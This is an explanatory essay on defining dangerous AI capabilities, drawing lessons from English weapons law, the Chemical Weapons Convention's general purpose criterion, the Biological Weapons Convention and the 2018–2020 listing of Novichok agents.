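# Defining dangerous AI capabilities when models can produce new harmful things: lessons from chemical arms control

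## Ways to define a dangerous thing

Any law, treaty or company policy that restricts dangerous things must define them, and many do so with a list. A list of banned weapons or controlled chemicals is clear and easy to apply, but it can include only what its drafters knew about, and people keep making new things. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, deals with this by banning toxic chemicals according to why people hold them, so it also covers poisons nobody has invented yet. Developers and legislators working on artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar problem, because they are trying to state in advance which abilities of an AI system would be too dangerous, when some of the harmful things it might help make do not exist yet.

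Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from many examples instead of following hand-written rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines generative AI as AI that uses learned patterns to create new content, such as text, images or audio. Models trained on biological or chemical data can create new proteins and molecules. A generative model's output resembles its training examples but need not copy any of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a model that produced a working fluorescent protein sharing only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Other researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory.

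An unfamiliar sequence does not by itself make an organism harmful, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then built and tested. They are more immediately concerned about known harmful functions reappearing in unfamiliar sequences, which safety checks may miss because they often rely on similarity to known hazards. A definition can therefore fail by missing the rare new thing that is harmful or by covering the very many that are not.

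### Four kinds of definition

The law on carrying weapons in England and Wales uses all four main kinds of definition, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Offensive Weapons, Knives, Bladed and Pointed Articles*, covers each one.

The simplest way to define a dangerous thing is to name it. An order under the Criminal Justice Act 1988 lists particular weapons, and the Crown Prosecution Service can prosecute people who keep one of them even in private. The order did not cover the cyclone knife, whose cutting edges form a helix, until Parliament added it in 2019.

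A family definition describes a structure and covers every item that shares it, including items that nobody has made. For example, the law restricts articles in public places if they have a blade or a sharp point, except for folding pocketknives with blades no longer than three inches. This rule covers a knife of a new design as soon as it is made. For chemicals, the shared structure would be a part of the molecule.

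A function-based definition covers anything that has a particular effect, whatever it is made of. The Offensive Weapons Act 2019 restricts carrying a "corrosive substance", meaning one "capable of burning human skin by corrosion". Strong drain cleaner and paint stripper meet that test, but household bleach and table vinegar are too weak. Effects usually vary in degree, so the drafter also has to decide how strong the effect must be.

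The last kind of definition depends on the purpose of the person who holds the thing. Under the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, an offensive weapon includes any article that its carrier intends to use for causing injury, so a hammer can be a tool or a weapon depending on what its carrier intends. The Act also covers articles "made or adapted" for causing injury, such as a truncheon or a deliberately broken bottle. For these, what matters is the purpose of whoever made or altered the object, which is generally evident from the object itself.

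| Definition | Everyday example | New things covered | Harmless things caught | How to check | Evidence needed for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | Cyclone knife | None, until someone amends the list | Few, such as ceremonial swords | Compare the item with the entry | Possession of the named item |
| By family | Anything with a blade or point | All that share the structure | Many, including kitchen knives and work tools | Look and measure | Possession, plus the structure |
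| By function | Liquid that burns skin | All that have the effect | Some, including drain cleaner | Test it, or know its effects already | Possession, plus the effect |
| By purpose | Any object carried to hurt someone | All | Few, if the court judges the purpose correctly | The object alone is not enough | Possession, plus the intention |

Definitions further down the table cover more things, but it is generally harder to prove that something meets them. Whether a knife is on a list of named weapons can depend on a simple fact, such as whether it contains metal screws, which a police officer can check without an expert. But the entry for "zombie knives" requires judgment, because it depends on whether words or images on the knife suggest a violent use, and prosecutors leave that to the magistrates. A function-based rule covers new things in principle, but nobody can test a substance that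 does not exist, and making a suspected poison to test it may be the act that the rule should prevent.

Purpose is the hardest to prove because it is a fact about a person. When someone is charged with carrying an ordinary object as a weapon, the prosecution must prove a specific intention to injure, according to *Offensive weapons*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press. The offence of carrying a blade requires no proof of intent. A 1996 UK parliamentary answer, also titled *Offensive weapons*, explained that the blade offence carried a lighter penalty at the time and that the choice between the two charges depended on the available evidence. Presumably some people who meant harm faced the lesser charge because possession of a knife is easier to prove than intent.

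### Who has to prove the purpose

Under the broader rules, purpose can also serve as an excuse. A ban on carrying blades would otherwise cover chefs taking their knives to work, so the law allows a defence of good reason, with specific provision for work, religion and national costume. A plumber may carry drain cleaner for a similar reason. Once the prosecution has proved that someone carried a blade or an offensive weapon in public, the carrier must prove the excuse on the balance of probabilities (more likely true than not). In *Anthony Kalinga v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal quoted the 1953 wording that puts this burden on the accused. The Crown Prosecution Service adds that a court may reject the carrier's explanation even when the prosecution cannot contradict it.

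Who has to prove the holder's purpose can matter as much as the definition. If the authorities must prove that the purpose was harmful, some dangerous people will go free for lack of evidence. If holders must prove that it was harmless, honest people have to account for themselves and lose the case if doubt remains. A broad definition that excuses harmless purposes is a workable compromise as long as most holders can easily show what they are doing, as a plumber can.

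### Covering a thing and finding it

A definition determines what a rule covers, but not whether anyone can detect a breach or will respond to one.

British law on child sexual abuse images illustrates the gap between an open-ended definition and a detection method that relies on a list. The law covers AI-generated images as well as photographs. At the border, officers check phones against a police database of files found in earlier investigations. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a scan takes about 15 seconds and detects only known material. It will therefore miss new images, even though they are just as illegal as old ones. After a match, police must still investigate and prosecutors must agree to bring a case.

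### The artifact, the model and the user

The same Act shows that a rule about AI can address the harmful artifact, the model that can produce it, or the person who uses the model. Here the artifact is an image, but in other fields it might be a molecule, an organism or a computer program.

Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, abuse images were illegal and so was making them, but the models used to make them were legal, even when offenders had trained them further on abuse images for that purpose. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a "thing" that someone has made or adapted for creating such images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service. There are defences for preventing and investigating crime and for the work of the security services and the communications regulator, and another part of the Act lets ministers authorise testing. Section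 72 was not in force when the Act became law.

The government intends the offence to cover only offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery, not general AI developers. The words "made or adapted", which are close to the wording of the 1953 weapons law, limit the offence in this way. They suit a model altered for one criminal use but may be less clear for one altered only slightly. Courts have had trouble applying "adapted" even to simple objects. One decision treated unscrewing a pool cue, so that the butt end could serve as a club, as a possible adaptation, which Oxford University Press' chapter considers too broad.

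A purpose test is harder to apply to general-purpose models than to chemicals. A court can ask what the holder of a bottle of acid meant to do with it, but a widely available chatbot has millions of users with different purposes, and its developer may have had none of the harmful ones in mind. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that training determines a model's capabilities and that every product built on the model inherits them, though no single product shows them all. They examined the rules of 19 countries and the European Union and found that prohibitions concern what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. In their view, this means enforcement has to wait for harm.

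Rules for models can apply earlier, but they leave out the user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises existing company and government thresholds because they set duties for developers as capability rises but include little about who may obtain that capability. This matters because, as Chan and colleagues stress, biological risk from AI depends on the user's expertise, intent and access to laboratories and materials, as well as on what the model can do.

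### What the AI terms mean

Four terms recur in discussions of dangerous AI, and none of them has a definite content until someone has decided what counts as dangerous.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one from the AI company Anthropic: the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is a function-based definition of a dangerous model. It covers help with a weapon that is on no list, if the people applying the definition recognise it as a weapon. They must also decide how much help is significant.

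Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold uses the amount of calculation that went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely connected with harm, as is true of the easiest measures to check for weapons. A risk threshold states what likelihood and severity of harm is too much, and would be the best guide if anyone could estimate risk reliably. Capability is easier to assess than risk and more closely connected with harm than compute. It is still only a proxy, because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues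 recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them.

A red line is an outright prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the idea draws on arms control and humanitarian law. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" lines by the end of 2026. Clear lines are hard to draw. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) lists advice on weapons of mass destruction as a candidate for prohibition but concedes that this is hard to define, because what counts as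 effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

Both narrow and precise red lines have drawn objections. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that red lines written case by case are always reactive, because people discover and add new dangerous outputs only after they occur. This is the familiar weakness of a list. One of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the risk that prompted it. He was talking about AI systems that improve themselves, but a ban on named chemicals has the same defect.

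A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help cause serious harm. Testers usually cannot have the system help with the dangerous task itself. Bengio and colleagues explain that a study of AI help with weapons development might break national security law or weapons treaties, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Choosing these substitutes requires a view of which harms matter and what producing them would involve.

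Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of causing harm compared with the tools that person already has. Researchers estimate it by giving one group access to a model and another group only existing tools, such as the internet, and comparing how well they do on a task. Uplift varies a good deal with the task. In a randomised study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology-related laboratory work, although novices made modest gains at intermediate steps. A 2026 study of biosecurity tasks done on a computer found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Uplift also varies with the user. A lone novice may gain information and still lack the skill to use it, while a well-resourced state programme gains less in relative terms but can do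 more with a small improvement. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for different groups of users.

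## The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines all four kinds of definition. The ban depends on what a chemical does and why someone holds it. The treaty also lists chemicals by name and family, mainly to determine what governments must report and where inspectors may go. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference.

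### What the treaty bans

Article I, as printed in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, commits each member state "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer chemical weapons. States may not use them, make military preparations to use them, or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids. They must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons plants they already have. Because these duties fall on governments, Article VII requires each state to pass criminal laws that apply the same prohibitions to people and companies.

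Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention ...". This exception and its condition make up the general purpose criterion. The definition also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions. Each part counts separately, so an empty gas shell is a chemical weapon.

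A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or how it is made, so it covers newly invented poisons.

This definition is based on function but, unlike the English rule on liquids that burn skin, it sets no minimum strength. Many medicines and cleaning products can kill in a large enough dose, so the definition covers a huge number of harmless holdings, which the purpose test then has to exclude.

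The treaty permits four groups of purposes. Peaceful purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. Protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, directly relate to defence against toxic chemicals. Military purposes are permitted if they do not depend on the chemicals' toxicity as a method of warfare, such as use as rocket fuel. The last group is law enforcement, including domestic riot control, and states disagree about how far this permission extends.

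The condition about types and quantities prevents a holder from escaping the ban simply by claiming a good purpose, because inspectors can check which chemicals it holds and how much, even though they cannot check its intentions. The condition is less useful for detecting misuse by large industrial users, since a factory with a real need for thousands of tonnes could divert a small part to weapons without its total looking unusual.

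### Applying the rule

An official deciding whether a particular stock of a chemical is a weapon could work through the definition in this order:

1. Toxicity: can the chemical kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action, or does it react to form one that can? If not, this part of the definition does not cover it.
2. Purpose: does the holder intend it for a permitted purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon.
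3. Type: is this chemical suitable for that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon.
4. Quantity: does the amount fit that purpose? If not, it is a chemical weapon. If it does, the holding is lawful, subject to tighter limits on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the strictest of the treaty's lists.

Armies used phosgene, a poisonous gas, in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A plastics plant can lawfully hold many tonnes, since its purpose is industrial and the amount fits its output. A laboratory that tests gas-mask filters can hold a few kilograms, but holding 50 tonnes would fail the criterion because that is far more than testing requires. An army that holds phosgene to fill shells fails the criterion because of its purpose, even if it has only one cylinder. If the army says it is testing masks, an official would have to look at the amount and at other evidence,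 such as whether the army also has shells to fill.

Suppose that a drug company discovers a very toxic compound that is on no list. A few grams kept for research would pass every step. Several tonnes would fail the quantity step if the company had no use for the compound beyond research, but that quantity might be lawful if the company later sold the compound as a pesticide. Even a few grams would fail the purpose step if the holder meant to poison someone. The type of chemical probably decides fewer cases by itself, but it would be enough to reject an army's claim that it kept a nerve agent as a cleaning solvent.

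| Holding | Chemical weapon? | Deciding step | Covered by routine reports on plants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics plant making 20,000 tonnes of phosgene a year | No | Passes all four | Yes |
| Mask-testing laboratory with 5 kilograms of phosgene | No | Passes all four | No |
| Army with phosgene for filling shells | Yes | Purpose | Not if it bought the gas from a domestic plant |
| Drug company with 5 grams of a new compound for research | No | Passes all four | No |
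| Drug company with 5 tonnes of that compound and no use beyond research | Yes | Quantity | Not on account of this compound alone |

The last column covers routine reporting by industry. States must separately declare any chemical weapons they have, whether or not the chemicals are on a list. They must also declare weapons plants, including plants for any unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon if the country uses no more than one tonne of it a year for permitted purposes. A government with a secret programme will presumably not declare its weapons or its plants.

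### What the Schedules do

The treaty has three lists, called Schedules, of chemicals that need regular attention from governments and inspectors. According to the annex that contains them, the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The Schedules have 47 numbered entries, but they cover far more than 47 chemicals because some entries define whole families. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty, gives the number of scheduled chemicals in the handbook's 2024 edition as 2,236. These are chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023, plus recent additions to Schedule 1. The families also include chemicals that nobody has declared or made.

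The treaty's guidelines assign chemicals to schedules by weighing their danger against their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use that either have a history as weapons or pose a high risk. A chemical may pose a high risk because it is very toxic and has other properties that suit a weapon, because it closely resembles a chemical already on Schedule 1, or because it is the last ingredient needed to make one. Sarin and ricin are on this list. Schedule 2 is for chemicals, many of them precursors, that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have served as weapons, or could help to make them, but that industry may produce on a large scale. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are on Schedule 3, despite their history as weapons, because factories use so much of them.

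Placing a chemical on Schedule 1 also restricts a state to using it for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and the amounts must be "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for these purposes. This wording requires the state to justify what it holds, much as English law requires a person carrying a knife in public to prove a good reason.

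For everything else, the duty to report depends mostly on volume. The limits below are annual.

| Chemicals | Sites that a state must declare | Sites open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Approved production facilities, but not research or medical laboratories making under 100 grams | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Those making, processing or consuming more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Those above 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes respectively |
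| Schedule 3 | Those making more than 30 tonnes | Those making more than 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Those making more than 200 tonnes in total, or more than 30 tonnes at one plant of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Those making more than 200 tonnes, either in total or of one such chemical at one plant |

The rules for unlisted organic chemicals (carbon compounds) exempt sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. The limit is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because many known chemical weapons contain these elements, so a plant that handles them may be easier to convert to weapons production.

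These limits suit bulk industry better than small quantities of a new poison. If a plant made 20 tonnes a year of an unlisted phosphorus compound and nothing else, its government would not have to include the plant in the annual list, even though 20 tonnes of a nerve agent would be a serious military stockpile.

### How states change the lists

Article XV makes the Schedules easier to change than the ban. An amendment to the main text requires a special conference at which a majority of all member states vote in favour and none votes against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A single state can therefore block an attempt to widen or narrow the definition of a chemical weapon.

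The lists have a shorter procedure, which any member state may start by proposing a change. The OPCW's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An unopposed change can therefore take about 14 months. If any state objects, the decision passes to the full conference of member states, which can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

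States first used this procedure to add chemicals in 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020. For the 23 years before that, the treaty covered new poisons only through the general purpose criterion and the existing chemical families.

### What inspectors check

The OPCW also inspects plants that make unlisted chemicals. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, of which 137 were at such plants, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 sites (OPCW, 2025). Inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals averaged about eight inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), compared with 18 at Schedule 2 sites.

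But at these plants the inspectors are still looking for listed chemicals. They aim to confirm that the plant's activities match its declaration and, in particular, that it has no Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples to check for undeclared chemicals from any Schedule. An observant inspector might notice something strange about a plant making a new poison, such as safety equipment far beyond what its stated product needs. But the sampling would not be designed to find the poison, and a correct laboratory result could show that no listed chemical was present.

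The rules also limit inspections. At Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, a visit can last no more than 24 hours unless the state agrees to extend it, and the state receives at least 120 hours' notice. Inspectors may see records only if both sides agree that it would help. A country that has declared *N* such sites can receive at most 3 + 0.05*N* of these visits a year, or 20, whichever is lower. The limit is therefore eight visits for a country with 100 sites and 20 for a country with 340 or more. In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit only 2% of them in a year.

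Governments first have to report their sites. By the end of March 2026, 90 states had declared relevant activities for 2024 and another 11 had reported that they had none, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The other 92 members had sent no such declaration. Many of them probably have no chemical industry large enough to declare, but a missing declaration doesn't show whether a country has nothing to report or has not checked. Only 72 states met the deadline for their 2025 declarations.

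Money also limits inspections. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for "restoring 241 industry inspections" a year, about a fifth more than the OPCW carried out in 2024. More inspections of the same kind would improve the chance of finding an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical but would help less with finding unlisted ones.

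The treaty does have a form of inspection as broad as its ban. Any member state that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, even if the suspicion concerns an unlisted chemical. The accused state cannot refuse, although the Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. In its 2025 background paper, the OPCW reported 4,891 industry inspections since 1997 and no request for a challenge inspection. States have practical as well as diplomatic reasons to be cautious about requesting one. After a workshop of 41 specialists and officials, Pearson (2002) reported in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* that practice runs had revealed significant logistical problems.

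Pearson, a British arms control scholar, objected to descriptions of unlisted nerve agents as a gap in the treaty, because the Schedules were never meant to be complete and never could be. He is right about the law, since the ban already covers such agents. But workshop participants also worried that governments were treating the treaty as narrower than it is, and wanted them to recognise that Schedule 1 does not define its scope. If inspectors spend nearly all their time on listed chemicals, officials and companies may well come to think that the ban covers only those chemicals.

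National law can close part of the gap, because police and customs officers are not bound by the OPCW's inspection limits. Pearson therefore wanted every state to write the general purpose criterion into its own law, so that terrorists could not obtain chemicals in a country that had banned only the listed ones. But of 24 countries in the UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, the OPCW found that only 14 had comprehensive laws to implement the treaty. Five had partial laws and five had none, including two that had not joined the treaty.

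### Why the drafters chose purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, the first widely adopted ban on chemical warfare, had less need for a purpose test because it bans only use, and an army's purpose is clear when it releases gas over enemy trenches. The Protocol prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", as well as bacteriological methods of warfare. That wording is open-ended enough to include gases invented later, although governments went on to argue about tear gas and herbicides. States could still make and store chemical weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

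A ban on possession has to distinguish weapons from ordinary industrial stock. Chlorine and phosgene were among the main chemical weapons of the First World War, and industry still needs both. A treaty that simply banned a list of chemicals would have had to either include these two and close the factories that use them, or leave them out and let armies keep them. The list would also have omitted agents that military laboratories were keeping secret. To add one, a government would have had to reveal that it existed, which might have helped others make it.

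An early form of the purpose test dates from 1954, when West Germany promised not to make chemical weapons on its territory. A protocol to the Brussels Treaty, a Western European defence pact, defined these weapons by the military use of a substance's toxic or similar properties. The definition excluded quantities no larger than peaceful civilian uses required. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applied the same approach worldwide, and the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention followed it. A late draft in the United Nations digital library has the criterion in its final wording.

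The Biological Weapons Convention words the test slightly differently. Its Article I prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce) of "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The chemical treaty refers to what the holder intends, whereas the biological one refers to what the holder could justify, which is perhaps easier for an outsider to judge. Both treaties cover toxins, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, and the biological one does so whatever their origin or method of production.

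### The same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how the criterion works without a verification system. The treaty has no inspectorate and no equivalent of the Schedules. It took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for its formal administration.

The Soviet Union was by then expanding a secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to belong to the civilian drug industry. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and although American officials suspected the truth, they could not prove it from outside the country. Vladimir Pasechnik, a former director of one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the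 programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The treaty's definition covered the Soviet programme. Article I applied to natural anthrax and to any strain that Soviet scientists might have engineered, and no peaceful purpose could justify the quantities involved. But the breach was hard to detect, because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Other countries learned most of what they knew from an accident and from people who had worked in the programme. The treaty's formal remedy was also weak, because a state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

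It is harder to say what inspectors would have achieved. Routine visits might have made it riskier to hide weapons work in civilian factories, but a government can also move such work to undeclared sites. The Soviet case is good evidence that a broad ban alone will not stop a determined state, but it gives no reason to prefer a narrower one. A narrower ban would have been just as hard to check and would have given Soviet lawyers more room to defend the programme.

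An article by Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby in CBW Magazine (2024) covers the negotiations from 1994 to 2001 in which governments tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that the proposed measures would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Since then, states have relied mainly on annual information exchanges, in which many do not take part, and on a support unit with only a handful of staff.

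In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to consider compliance and verification, among other subjects, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two less ambitious bodies, one to review scientific developments and the other to promote international cooperation. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI verification system for the treaty. As of late 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

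## Novichok and epibatidine: poisons used while on no list

Since 2018, other governments have accused Russia of several poisonings with chemicals that were not on any of the treaty's Schedules at the time. The earlier cases involved Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret. The most recent involved epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia denies responsibility for all the poisonings. The general purpose criterion already banned killing people with these chemicals, so the cases mainly help show what a list adds to a broad ban and how far other states can enforce that ban against a powerful state.

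### Early reports

*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that the Soviet Union developed the Novichok ("newcomer") agents during the Cold War in a programme called Foliant, and that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. Those governments did not try to include the agents in the treaty. That might have exposed their intelligence sources, and it would have revealed to every other country that a new class of nerve agent existed. The first version of Schedule 1 therefore omitted weapons that negotiators on both sides of the Cold War probably knew about.

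Descriptions of the agents reached the public anyway. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published what he said were their structures in a memoir in the late 2000s, and other books gave different ones. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, reviewed these accounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The study found that the accounts contradicted each other and that none included data an outsider could use to check them.

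The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the reports in 2011 and could not confirm them. Only a member state, not the Board, can propose a change to the Schedules, and none did for another seven years.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018 an attack in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter and two police officers. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, having either used the agent deliberately or lost control of it. Britain also accused Russia of failing for years to declare a weapons programme dating from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations unfounded.

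Britain then requested a Technical Assistance Visit, in which OPCW staff help a member state investigate. The team took its own samples from the victims and the surroundings, and several laboratories independently identified the same chemical Britain had reported. The OPCW's published report called it a toxic chemical, avoided the word "Novichok", and did not say who had used it.

Investigators were able to identify the poison even though it was not on the Schedules, because they had patients, contaminated places and a government that wanted the OPCW's help. But they had these only after the attack, and routine industry inspections had given no warning of it.

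In late June, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists and became ill within 15 minutes. Rowley survived, but Sturgess died nine days later, the only person killed by a chemical weapon in the UK.

The chemical can kill, and the person who brought it to Salisbury intended it to. It therefore fails the purpose test in the treaty's definition, whatever the quantity and whether or not it is on a list. Costanzi and Koblentz likewise note that the treaty prohibited the use of Novichok agents as weapons before states added them to Schedule 1. It also prohibited making or keeping them for that purpose.

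### Two ways to write a list

Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the Schedules at an Executive Council meeting in April 2018, and Russia suggested a change later that month. In May the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board to review new types of nerve agent. The Board identified several chemical families that might be relevant and found no commercial source or current use for any of them. It lacked reliable information on how toxic they were, how to detect them and how to treat victims.

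The Board asked governments to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent scientific papers and patents that Russian officials had already cited to suggest that Western countries had invented or produced Novichok. Kelle concludes that the documents did not support this. Most of the relevant patents, for example, concerned medical treatments and mentioned Novichok only in long lists of poisons.

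In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed amending Schedule 1. Russia submitted its own proposal on 30 November. Both proposals included chemicals from the same two families of Novichok agents but defined them very differently.

The joint proposal used broad family definitions, which fix part of a molecule and let other parts vary within stated limits, so the possibilities multiply. For example, a definition that left three parts open and allowed 100 choices for each would cover a million chemicals. Kelle estimates that the joint proposal covered about 300 billion possible structures, leaving out some of the permitted variations. With those included, the number has no theoretical limit.

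Russia's proposal defined the same two families so narrowly that they covered only seven chemicals. It also included chemicals that the joint proposal left out.

| | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The two shared Novichok families | About 300 billion possible structures | 7 chemicals |
| Other chemicals that some sources call Novichoks | None | 1 chemical, and a group of 14 that Russia later withdrew |
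| Unrelated nerve agents | None | Two families that the United States had studied but never made into weapons |
| Main objection | Includes weakly toxic chemicals and may miss other dangerous families | Easy to avoid with a small change to a molecule, and may miss other dangerous families |

Critics of the joint proposal, including Russia, said that some of the chemicals it covered might not be very toxic, and they were probably right. Nobody has made more than a tiny fraction of the 300 billion, so nobody can have tested them all against the treaty's guidelines for Schedule 1. Even the toxicity of the best-known chemicals is uncertain. Costanzi and Koblentz report that computer studies disagreed with Mirzayanov's high figures.

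Listing harmless chemicals causes practical problems only if someone wants to use them. English law on carrying blades needs a defence for chefs because ordinary people need knives. The advisory board found no one who needed these chemicals, and the US Commerce Department asked companies in 2019 whether the proposed additions would affect their business. A company might still discover a useful, weakly toxic member of one of the families. Schedule 1 would then prevent the company from selling it as, say, an industrial additive.

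A short list avoids this problem, and states can examine the evidence for each chemical on it. But a weapons chemist could slightly change a listed molecule to make one that is just as poisonous and not on the list. A short list also reveals which chemicals its drafters consider dangerous, which worried states throughout the negotiations. A family definition reveals less because it doesn't distinguish its most dangerous members from its least dangerous.

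Broad definitions are harder to use at a border or in an office. A chemist can compare a molecule with a family definition fairly easily, but Kelle points out that many of the people who enforce the treaty are not chemists and work from lists of names. Software could do the comparison for them, but someone would first have to build tools that non-chemists can use, and states would have to agree on how to test and approve them.

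For the Novichok families, the broad approach seems better. The main argument against it is that it restricts harmless chemicals, but almost nobody was using the ones in these families. It would cause much more trouble with a family that included common medicines or pesticides.

### Adoption in 2019

In January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus, although Russia distanced itself from the decision. In February the Council voted against Russia's proposal. Russia had submitted the proposal's five parts as a package, and OPCW staff had concluded that one of them, the group of 14 chemicals, did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1.

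Either decision would have become final if no state had objected within 90 days. On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the vote against Russia's. Both proposals then went to the full conference of member states. Russia offered to merge them, but the three sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September Russia withdrew the disputed part of its proposal, and in November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus.

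Costanzi and Koblentz say the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the formal notification, while Kelle gives 20 June. Either date is about 20 months after the first formal proposal and 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. States agreed on the changes while bitterly divided over Salisbury and over chemical weapons in Syria, and Costanzi and Koblentz call this a victory for diplomacy. The process was also slow, considering that the agents had already killed someone and had no known peaceful use.

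### What listing added

Because the ban already applied, listing mainly added reporting and inspection requirements. Before June 2020 a government could make a small amount of a Novichok agent to test protective equipment without declaring the laboratory to the OPCW. Since then it has had to declare the facility, submit its plans each year and accept inspections. The agents now also count towards the one-tonne limit on each state's total holdings of Schedule 1 chemicals.

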